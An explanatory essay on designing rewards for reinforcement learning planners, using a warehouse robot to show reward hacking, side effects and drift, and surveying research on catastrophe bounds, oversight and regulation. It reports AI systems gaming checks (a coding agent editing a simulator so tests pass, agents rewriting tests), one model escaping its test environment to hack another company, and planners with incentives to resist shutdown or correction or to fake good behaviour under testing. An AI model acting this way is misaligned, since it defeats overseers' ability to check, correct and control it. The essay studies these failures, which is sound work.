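# Designing rewards and constraints for reinforcement learning planners whose behaviour may drift

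## How a planner uses its reward, and how its behaviour can drift

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and adjusts itself to make high rewards more likely. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go and chess, to control robot hands, and more recently to turn language models into agents that write software and operate other programs. Somebody has to decide how a computer will calculate the reward, which is harder than it looks.

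Rewards are hardest to design for agents that plan. A reinforcement learning planner predicts the results of possible courses of action and picks the one with the most predicted reward. This makes it useful on long tasks, but if some plan scores well without doing the job, a planner that searches widely enough will find it. Such plans usually exist, because a computer can only reward what it can measure. An agent may therefore work well for months and then drift, meaning that its behaviour moves away from what the designers intended even though they have not changed the reward.

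### The parts of a planner

For a robot that fetches parcels in a warehouse, the *state* is the situation at one moment: where the robot stands, what it carries, where the shelves and parcels are, and how much of the shift remains. The robot often observes only part of the state, since a forward-facing camera does not show the crate behind it. An *action* is one thing the robot can do in one time step, such as moving a metre or closing its gripper. Each action leads to a new state and brings a *reward*, which is a single number.

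*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes the reward function as a program that runs at the end of every time step and outputs one number. A company's reward function might query a database for the profit made in that step. The program calculates the number only from its inputs, regardless of what its programmers intended.

The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action in a given state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network that assigns each available action a probability. Training tries to raise the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over a whole course of action. Many designers count later rewards for less, multiplying a reward that lies k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1:

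G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to finish sooner. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward.

A planner also needs to learn two kinds of prediction. The *world model* predicts what each action will lead to. The *value function* estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from a given state onwards. Reward and value often differ. For example, a robot walking away from the packing table with an empty gripper loses points at every step, but its state may have a high value because a full shelf is close by.

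### A robot with three plans

The robot works a shift of 20 steps. It earns +10 each time the scanner at the packing table reads a parcel, and −1 for every step, to discourage delay. This is the *proxy reward*, the reward as written. It stands in for the *intended reward*, the score the designers would give if they could judge every outcome correctly. The designers care about parcels reaching the table and how long this takes. They also care about the crates stacked around the warehouse, each worth 20, but nobody thought to include the crates in the proxy reward.

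| Plan | What the robot does | Scans | Proxy return | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes the safe route, 6 steps per parcel | 3 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 10 |
| B | Takes a short cut, 4 steps per parcel, and breaks one crate per trip | 5 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 30 − 100 = −70 |
| C | Spends 6 steps moving the scanner, then rescans one parcel every 2 steps | 7 | 70 − 20 = 50 | −20 |

Plan A makes three trips in 18 steps and idles for the last two, which still carry a penalty of 1 each. Plan B delivers the most parcels and does the most damage. Plan C delivers nothing to the packing table, so the designers lose 20 steps. From best to worst, the proxy ranks the plans C, B, A. The designers would rank them A, C, B, with plan B last even though it looks the most productive.

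While the robot keeps to the safe route, each scan corresponds to a delivery and the crates stay whole, so the proxy return and the intended value agree exactly. A designer who had only watched plan A would see no reason to change the reward.

### One planning step

Suppose the robot has five possible actions at each step. A 20-step shift then allows 5²⁰ sequences, about 95 trillion, and the robot cannot check them all before it has to move. So the planner first draws candidate plans, either at random or from its policy, which has already learned which actions tend to be worth considering.

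It then runs each candidate through the world model and adds up the predicted rewards. Looking ahead the full 20 steps is slow, and prediction errors accumulate with each step, so planners commonly stop early and use the value function to estimate the remaining reward. Suppose the robot looks 6 steps ahead. By then, plan A has delivered one parcel, for a total of 10 − 6 = 4. Plan B also has a total of 4, with one parcel delivered and the second trip half done. Plan C has a total of −6, because the robot has spent all 6 steps pushing the scanner. The planner would never choose C based on these totals alone. But the remaining 14 steps are worth 6 under plan A, 26 under plan B and 56 under plan C. If the value function has learned these figures correctly, adding them gives 10, 30 and 50, the full returns in the table.

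The robot now takes only the first action of the best plan, observes the resulting state, and searches again from there. It then uses the new experience to correct the world model where a prediction failed, move the value estimates towards the returns it actually received, and make the policy more likely to propose actions that worked. Murphy describes similar roles for the policy and value estimates in AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi. The policy limits the breadth of the search by steering it towards promising moves, and the value estimate at the end of each line of play limits its depth.

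Some agents use the world model only during training, to generate imagined experience for the policy, and then act on the policy without searching. Others learn without a separate model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this approach model-free, because the agent has no access to the functions that govern the environment's changes and rewards, and learns good actions directly by trying them. Holtman counts even these agents as having a limited world model, because what they learn still encodes how actions lead to reward. The classification matters less than one might expect for the designers of the warehouse robot, because the robot can arrive at Plan C through either search while acting or earlier training.

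### More search, same reward

Whether the planner chooses A, B or C depends on how many candidate plans it considers. Suppose it draws candidates at random, and half are versions of plan A, one in a hundred uses the short cut (B), one in ten thousand moves the scanner (C), and the rest achieve nothing. (These shares are invented for illustration.) With 10 candidates, the planner will almost certainly find A, but has about a 10 per cent chance of finding B and a 0.1 per cent chance of finding C, so it will usually take the safe route. With 1,000, it is nearly sure to find B and has about a 10 per cent chance of finding C, so it will usually break crates. With 100,000, it is nearly sure to find C, so the parcels will almost always stop moving.

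Looking further ahead has a similar effect. Without a value function, the planner counts only the rewards within its planning horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. Plan B scores higher than plan C with a horizon of 4 to 9 steps, and the two tie from 10 to 13. From 14 steps on, plan C scores higher because the horizon is long enough for the benefit of moving the scanner to outweigh the time spent moving it.

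An engineer who fits a faster processor or lengthens the horizon can therefore take the robot from A to B to C without changing the reward. The proxy return rises from 10 to 30 to 50, so both upgrades look successful on a chart of reward over time, but the intended value goes from 10 to −70 to −20.

### Language model agents

The same terms roughly fit the language model agents that companies train by reinforcement learning. Training starts from a model that has learned to imitate text written by people and, usually, demonstrations of the kind of task the agent will perform. This model is the starting policy, which reinforcement learning then adjusts.

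In the simplest arrangement, the model gives one answer and receives one score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a single-step decision problem in which the state is the prompt, the action is the entire answer, and the episode then ends. When the score is based on human ratings, people cannot rate every answer the model produces in training, so engineers use the ratings they have to train a second model, the reward model, which scores the answers. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this reward model as an imitation of human evaluation. Like the scan count, it is a proxy, but a much more complicated one.

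Agents that use tools take many steps. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the state is the interaction history so far, and an action is a stretch of text, which may be a reply, a code edit or a tool call. Reward often arrives only when the task is over. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses a program that checks the result and returns 1 or 0. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the final reward is a weighted sum, R = Σ λᵢRᵢ, with weights that someone has to choose. Verified task completion counts most, and other terms cover such things as style rules and the use of particular tools. Designers can also reward progress along the way. Zhang and colleagues give a general formula that allows a reward on completion, further rewards for sub-steps, and zero otherwise.

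REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods for learning from such scores, samples several attempts at the same task, subtracts a baseline from each score, and shifts the policy towards the attempts whose adjusted scores are positive. If four attempts at a programming task score 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the baseline is their average, 0.25, the update makes the successful attempt more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each of the others less likely with a weight of 0.25. These weights depend only on the scores, so they would be the same if the successful attempt passed because the agent rewrote the test.

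Planning is harder to locate in language-model agents. Calling such an agent a planner describes how it behaves, and an engineer may not be able to point to the part that does the planning. The agent may write out several approaches and their likely results before it acts, but it need not have a separate routine that adds up returns. Murphy notes that in language models the policy and the world model are the same model. Often the reward function does not run once the agent is in use, and what remains is a policy that training has pushed towards high-scoring behaviour.

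### Two documents from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the problem well before language model agents existed. The paper aimed to discuss machine learning accidents without relying on scenarios about superintelligence, and it sorted them by where the design process goes wrong. The designer may write the wrong objective, which leads either to negative side effects, meaning harm to things the objective leaves out, or to *reward hacking*, in which the agent earns high proxy reward in a way that fails the task. The designer may instead know the right objective but be unable to check it often. Or the objective may be sound and the trouble may come from learning, through risky experiments or situations unlike the training data. The paper's recurring example was an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is faster, or close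 its eyes if its reward depends on seeing no mess. In the paper's terms, plan B has a negative side effect and plan C is a reward hack.

In December of that year, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a real agent, unlike the imaginary cleaning robot, trained on a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for completing it. OpenAI had included the game in an internal racing benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, even though it kept catching fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way along the course.

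This was one agent in one game, and it harmed nobody. Still, the score had seemed reasonable to competent people, and it had worked for human players, who mostly took finishing to be the aim of a race. The agent did not start with that aim, and its reward did not give it one.

### Four routes to drift

If the designers leave the reward alone, the planner's behaviour can change only if something else does. That can be the amount of search, the situation, what the agent has learned, or the reward signal itself once the agent can influence it.

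Stronger search takes the robot from plan A to B to C. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) notes that when a task description is even slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an elaborate solution that a poorer one misses, so the poorer algorithm ends up closer to what the designer wanted. Search can also exploit errors in the world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If the robot's model wrongly shows a gap between two shelves, every route through the gap looks short, so a planner comparing thousands of routes will rank those highest and the robot will drive into a shelf. This failure can be detected because the robot doesn't receive the reward it predicted, whereas plan C gives no such sign because the robot receives the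 full 50.

An agent's behaviour can become harmful in a new situation even if the agent itself has not changed. Suppose that during training the short cut ran through an empty aisle, so plan B had a proxy return of 30 and an intended value of 30. If someone later stacks crates in the aisle, the proxy return is still 30, but the intended value drops to −70. Amodei and colleagues warned of this problem, noting that cleaning strategies learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. A related failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns an aim that matched the reward in training but departs from it in new situations.

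Further learning is a risk for any agent that keeps updating in use. Suppose the robot has never considered plan C, and one day a parcel slips and passes the scanner twice. The second scan earns +10 for almost no work. Through normal learning, the update makes the preceding actions slightly more likely and slightly raises the estimated value of the spot beside the scanner, so the next search covers that spot a little more often. The robot's experience also narrows, because its policy determines what data it collects, and a robot that spends its shifts beside the scanner learns nothing new about the aisles. Wang and colleagues treat this path from action through feedback to the next update as a separate stage in their account of how errors spread, because a mistake that enters there can persist. Amodei and colleagues describe an advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger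 type, which makes them more popular still, until a brief burst of clicks has led to permanent dominance.

An agent working in the real world may be able to influence its reward, because every reward exists somewhere physically, whether as a function stored on a computer or, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, as a set of preferences in somebody's head. They imagine a traffic system that can satisfy its users, and so earn a high reward, either by giving them good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Plan C also influences the reward, since the robot moves the instrument that supplies it. The full form of this behaviour is called reward tampering. Language model agents are often in a similar position. In *ProgAgent* the checker calculates the reward from the interaction history and the final state of the environment, including databases and workspace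 files. The agent's tool calls must be able to change that environment for it to do its job, but this means the agent can also change the evidence used to calculate its reward, and a carelessly written checker may not distinguish finished work from altered evidence.

In practice the routes combine. The robot finds plan C by searching widely, and it can carry the plan out only because the scanner isn't bolted down. Knowing which route is open is still useful, because a fix for one may do nothing for another. Freezing the robot's network after training stops further learning but leaves the crates in the aisle. Bolting the scanner to the floor rules out plan C, but the planner then chooses plan B, which has the next-highest proxy return, and the designers' loss rises from 20 to 70 a shift.

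## Why the reward matters more as the planner becomes more capable

The warehouse designers could quickly fix their reward by subtracting 20 for each broken crate and making the scanner ignore repeat readings. Plan A would then have both the highest proxy return and the highest intended value. Most known cases of reward hacking are about as harmless, and designers can usually fix them once they notice. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept this but argue that patching will fail for a sufficiently capable planner, which will have more ways to go wrong than anyone can list in advance. The worry is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

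The argument has four premises: people cannot write down everything they want, a stronger planner is more likely to exploit whatever they left out, most extreme outcomes that score well are bad, and it may be too late to change the reward by the time somebody notices the problem.

### The four premises

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward to a contract. Parties to a contract leave out things that a court could not observe or could not verify at reasonable cost, and they sometimes leave gaps on purpose, expecting a judge with better information to fill them later. The paper concludes that perfect reward specification is routinely impossible too. A warehouse owner doesn't need to tell a new employee not to smash the crates, but a robot has only the information its reward and training supply. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and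 colleagues, 2025) adds that a rule against unacceptable behaviour without loopholes might have to spell out an exponentially large number of cases.

The robot moved from plan A to B to C as its search widened. Bengio and colleagues describe the general pattern, Goodhart's law, in which optimising a proxy at first improves the thing it stands for but past some point makes it worse. Recent agents search in places their designers never considered. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* recounts an incident in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked a separate company in search of an answer key.

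Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which earns it an excellent score even though the grid is heading for a blackout.

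*Late correction.* Suppose a supervisor switches the robot off after step 10 of plan C. By then it has made two scans and earned 20 − 10 = 10, so it loses the other 40 points of its proxy return. The robot cannot prevent this, but a planner that understood its situation and could act on it would have a reason to. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that withholding reward from an advanced planner gives it a strong incentive to take people out of the loop, if it has the opportunity. This incentive does no harm until the planner can act on it, which is one reason the argument concerns future systems more than warehouse robots.

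### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

The third premise is the least obvious, because a planner might simply ignore whatever its reward leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which the planner will ruin it instead.

In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the planner can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100.

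The best the designers could get is 5 of each, for a total of 20. But revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the reward counts only those. A planner that maximises this reward takes everything from the other two. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the rest, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the total rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly, so a designer who checked early would have seen it rising.

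A fall from 20 to 14 is not catastrophic, but the main theorem concerns unlimited loss. It requires two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which typically happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, every fixed reward that omits something eventually leaves people as badly off as the floor on the missing attribute allows, however carefully they chose what to include.

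The possible loss therefore depends largely on the floor, the worst outcome the planner can bring about. The robot can break only five crates in a shift, so it can't destroy more than 100 points of value however well it plans. The grid agent could destroy far more, so its floor is much lower. On this account, a more capable planner is better at trading away things the reward leaves out to gain more reward, and it can also affect more of those things.

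### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund and colleagues ask instead how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent to make its reward safe. They write r* for the intended reward and r̂ for the proxy, and call both *consequentialist* because each scores only outcomes. The designers fix r̂ before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected r̂.

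The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or about what people want, like an untrained neural network. A humanoid robot running such a policy would fall over and lie there. The paper calls the best expected result of an uninformed policy the *contemporary value*, V₀, because it roughly matches life before anyone deployed the AI.

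When the reward function is uninformed, a highly capable agent rearranges the world to maximise an arbitrary score, and the result may be unrecognisable. The best expected result of this kind is called the *primordial value*, V̄, and is assumed to be close to zero and far below V₀. A catastrophe is any result below a safety threshold V†, which lies between V₀ and a point slightly above V̄ (V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ measures how much the primordial result varies).

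If the agent is to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the intended reward:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D

D measures how far the threshold lies above the primordial result. With a = V† and b = V̄ + σ̄/2, it equals a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)), and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The other factor, p, is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. It is calculated for the outcome with the highest average chance. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each has only a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, they need to identify about a million safe ones before they can expect the agent to be able to reach one.

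For the coding agent, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes, which is more data than anyone could supply. But the formula can give far smaller numbers. If V† is 0.5, the primordial term is 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least four million comparisons, which is expensive but possible.

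The gap arises because the terabytes measure a full description of an outcome, while D measures only the information needed to pick out an acceptable one. D would reach terabytes only if fewer than one outcome in 2 to the power of a trillion were acceptable. That is conceivable if outcomes are sequences of sensor readings, since nearly all possible sequences are noise. But a short program can rule out noise, and the theorem assumes that no such shortcut exists.

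### Testing the conditions

The theorem assumes that each outcome's score is independent of the others, so an agent that learns it is bad to break one crate learns nothing about breaking the next. The paper calls this a limitation and proves a second version, in which outcomes are grouped by score and the agent generalises perfectly within a group but not between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in the group.

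They argue that this chance may be no higher, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is plausible for narrow groups of nearly identical outcomes, but much less so for a broad group such as "the parcels arrive and the crates are whole", which the robot can reach by many routes in almost any warehouse. So the size of the bound depends on how broadly a learned reward generalises, which the theorem does not determine.

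The other conditions matter too:

- **A reward fixed in advance.** The designers have to prepare for every environment because they can't respond to the one the agent finds. The authors themselves think that a reward which people keep updating should do better.
- **Near-optimal planning.** The agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for its reward. No real system does this, and the theorem doesn't tell us how close a system must come before the danger starts.
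- **Outcome-only scoring.** Designers can also score actions directly, as they do when they train a system to copy what people do. But then somebody must already know which actions are good. A reward for curing cancer is attractive precisely because nobody knows how to do it.

Companies often train a model by reinforcement learning, stop early and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a model doesn't explicitly maximise anything while in use, although it may behave as if it did. This case covers many of the agents people use today, and Marklund and colleagues leave it for future work.

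The theorem makes the argument precise but does not settle it. It shows that a fixed outcome-based reward can require an impossible amount of information, and that whether the argument holds depends on how well a reward generalises and whether people can still change it.

### Why less optimisation can be worth more

The same paper contains a more encouraging result, which the authors call Goldilocks' Law. They limit the agent by making it choose a distribution over policies, P, that maximises

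λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence of P from P₀)

where P₀ spreads its choices evenly over the best uninformed policies. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At zero the agent stays with P₀, and as λ grows it follows the proxy more closely. However few bits the designers can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero with which the agent does better than V₀. The only condition is that some of those uninformed policies may turn out better than others in the real environment.

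The warehouse robot shows the same effect. If it draws plans at random in the same proportions as before and carries out the one with the highest proxy return, its average intended value depends on how many it draws:

| Candidate plans | Average intended value |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.5 |
| 5 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 50 | −21.6 |
| 1,000 | −65 |

With one candidate, the robot often wastes its shift. With five, it usually finds plan A and rarely finds plan B. With 50, it does worse than a robot that stands idle for the whole shift and scores −20.

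So a flawed reward can be useful if the planner doesn't pursue it too hard, but the right limit is difficult to find. Five is the best number here, but calculating that requires knowing what the crates are worth and how often plan B turns up, and designers who knew that would have put the crates in the reward. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a suitable limit exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. A tighter limit also gives up some of what a capable planner could achieve.

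### Better rewards, or no planner

Researchers who accept most of this argument still disagree about what to do. Some of those who expect AGI to come from reinforcement learning agents want reward function design to become its own research field. The reward is a tiny part of an agent's code, yet changing its sign would turn a program that learns to win at Othello into one that learns to lose. Most reinforcement learning research, however, is about how to maximise a reward that has already been chosen. In humans, innate drives act on the brain somewhat like a reward function, and most people grow up with some compassion and respect for norms. It may be possible to find out how this works and adapt it for AI.

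One can object that the same drives also produce cruel people, and that people rarely have the power a superhuman planner would have. Marklund and colleagues' theorem also suggests that intelligence alone won't make a fixed reward on outcomes safe. Supporters can answer that this is why the field should look beyond such rewards, and that if no safe reward exists, it would be valuable to learn that early.

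Bengio and colleagues would rather not build the planner. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act and goals of its own, and that removing any one of these prevents most loss-of-control risks. Their proposed *Scientist AI* keeps the intelligence but doesn't try to bring about any outcome. One part generates explanations of the available evidence, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

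A predictor could still acquire hidden goals in training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that this is unlikely. They require that training never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. They also rewrite its training text so that the statement "X" becomes "this person claimed X". The predictor then has to work out whether X is true, instead of learning to repeat it as a language model would. They prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share.

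The paper predicts that both numbers will be small, because a predictor could cause a complicated harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training pushes it to do so. The argument is reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure either number, and it gives requirements for the rewriting step but no finished algorithm.

The practical objection is that people want agents. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio acknowledges a "huge commercial incentive" to build systems that plan. A user could even turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. The best reply is to use the predictor as a guardrail. It estimates the probability that a planner's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) places the predictor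 in this role, alongside independent verification and operational controls. Somebody still has to define harm, so part of the original problem returns. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose blocking an action if it is too likely to break the safety rules under even one plausible reading of them. This is safer than trusting a single reading, but it will stop more harmless actions.

### Restricting planners by law

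Cohen and colleagues propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that some such agents would in theory be benign, but that researchers don't yet understand which ones or how to make them.

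The case for a ban rests on the difficulty of testing. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) says that developers can't find out whether a system would escape human control without giving it the opportunity. They could stage a fake opportunity, but a capable agent might recognise the test and behave well until deployment. Cohen pointed out that such tests could work for years and in hundreds of papers, then fail for the first agent that recognised them.

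Such a ban would also stop some harmless systems, as Cohen conceded. He suggested using the computing power used in training as a rough threshold and exempting systems that only imitate people. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead proposes legal limits on measured agency, while *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

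Restricting the horizon doesn't prevent every bad plan in the warehouse. A robot that looked no more than 9 steps ahead would never choose plan C, but it would still choose plan B and break the crates. Short horizons mainly guard against plans whose benefits come late, such as gaining control of the reward. In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) lists short-sightedness, pessimism about uncertain plans and imitation of people as ways to remove the incentive to take control, but adds that all of them seem to unavoidably make a system less capable. He concludes that countries will have to coordinate, since a developer who uses these methods may lose to one who doesn't.

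### Is the danger smaller than it looks?

Some researchers think that pretraining on human text removes most of the danger, because a language model learns a great deal about what people value, including that crates matter, before it receives any reward. They question the first premise's assumption that designers have to supply everything they want from scratch. A reward model built on such a language model starts with what that model has learned, so the human comparisons have less to add. If a safe reward requires closer to millions of bits of information than millions of terabytes, existing text may contain most of it.

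Cohen's interview supports part of this view. A system that imitates an essay writer may perform calculations no human could, but its essay will advance the writer's goals only about as well as a human essay would. He therefore expected pure imitators to stay near human levels of influence, and he thought language models at the time got their strength mainly from imitation.

There are two good replies. The first is that human text also contains human drives. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation may explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, which did nothing for the user's goal. The second is that companies also train models by reward, and the more they do this on long tasks, the less pretraining guarantees about how a model will behave. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that a system able to complete such tasks will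 tend to behave as if it wants things, so the mild behaviour of early chatbots is weak evidence about capable agents. Pretraining makes it easier for a model to know what people want, but further training still determines whether it acts on that knowledge.

Other approaches rely on regularly correcting the reward. Designers rarely leave a reward unchanged, though most of the formal results above assume that they do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed a planner whose reward people can replace at regular intervals. If nothing restricts how the planner behaves between replacements, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if it lowers one attribute only to raise another that the reward counts, people can guarantee an improvement at each step by always rewarding the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantee holds until the most important attributes matter equally.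 If the planner can also hold constant every attribute that the reward leaves out, the process leads to the best possible state.

This is probably the most serious challenge to the argument, because it removes the need for a complete reward. It also requires that the planner change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and that it not interfere with their corrections. A manager who inspects the warehouse after every shift loses five crates to plan B and then fixes the reward. An operator who inspects the grid every morning may be too late after one night. Designers can meet the first condition by slowing the planner down, which makes it somewhat less useful. The second is harder to secure, because a planner that expects a correction to lower its return has a reason to prevent it, as the robot did when the supervisor reached for the switch and it stood to lose 40 points.

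## Writing the task as a reward

Someone has to write the first version of a reward, however often people correct it later. The warehouse designers wrote theirs in one line and left out the crates. A more careful designer would first ask whether a score for each step can describe the task at all.

### What a reward on single steps can express

Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov* reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there. The agent adds up these rewards, and some ordinary instructions cannot be expressed as such a sum.

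In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treat a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of courses of action. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid. The acceptable policies are always going up, down, left or right, but no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

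A smaller version shows why. Suppose the robot passes two junctions on each trip and can take the left or right lane at each. Changing lanes blocks the other robots, so the acceptable routes are left-left and right-right. Suppose a reward gives both of these routes the highest possible return, V. Together, the two bad routes, left-right and right-left, use the same four moves as the good ones, so their returns must also add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V, which means that any reward that makes both good routes optimal makes the bad ones optimal too.

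The designers can get around this by adding memory to the state. If the state records which lane the robot took at the first junction, the reward can penalise a change at the second. But every addition gives the robot more states to learn about, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Some of the counterexamples also matter less than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines one in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so a reward that fails to distinguish them does no harm.

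For a small, fully known environment, Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in environments with a handful of states. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed widely. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. A designer who doesn't know which warehouse the robot will work in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even if one exists for each possible warehouse.

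Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three broad classes of task that cause trouble.

One class involves several objectives, as when the robot serves two customers and the designers want the worse-served customer to do as well as possible. The robot must then choose whom to serve next based on past deliveries, which a Markov reward ignores. In general, a single reward can reproduce a combination of several rewards only if the combination is a weighted sum. A single reward therefore cannot express "deliver as much as possible while keeping breakages below a limit", except in trivial cases. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards, kept separate, can always distinguish a chosen set of deterministic policies from the rest.

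Caution is also hard to express. If one plan earns 5 for certain and another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, the gamble has the higher average, 5.5, so the planner takes it. Economists model caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total. The certain plan then wins, with 2.2 against an average of 1.7. But the designers write rewards for steps, and the square roots of the steps do not add up to the square root of the total. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable courses of action in the same way, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. (The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly everyone uses.)

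The remaining class concerns what the agent *could* do. "Always be able to get back to the charger" requires the robot to stay where it can reach the charger, but not to go there. In a known warehouse, the designers could list every position from which the robot can reach the charger and penalise the rest, but moving a shelf could make the list wrong. No ordinary reward expresses such an instruction in every environment.

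These results apply a high standard, which is that the reward must rank all policies correctly. If the designers only want one particular deterministic policy to rank highest, some Markov reward will always achieve that. Skalse and Abate defend the higher standard by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters. The easier standard also requires the designers to know in advance which policy they want, in which case they have little need for a planner.

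### Paying for progress

The warehouse task is easy to express as a reward but may still be hard to learn. If only one sequence of six actions delivered a parcel, a robot acting at random would find it about once in 5⁶ = 15,625 attempts, and every failure would earn the same reward. Designers therefore often add bonuses for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*.

Suppose the robot is trained on single trips. It starts three steps from the packing table with a parcel in its gripper, and the trip ends when it delivers. Going straight there earns 10 − 3 = 7. The designers now add a bonus of 3 for every step towards the table, which raises the total to 16. A step away from the table earns −1 and the step back earns 3 − 1 = 2, so each shuffle away and back adds 1 to the total. With no time limit or discounting, the best policy is to keep shuffling and never deliver.

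In lecture slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) uses nearly the same numbers and describes a real case from 1998. Two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

The standard solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay this bonus for moving from s to the next state s′:

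F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a plan that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. All plans from that state receive the same bonus, so their ranking doesn't change.

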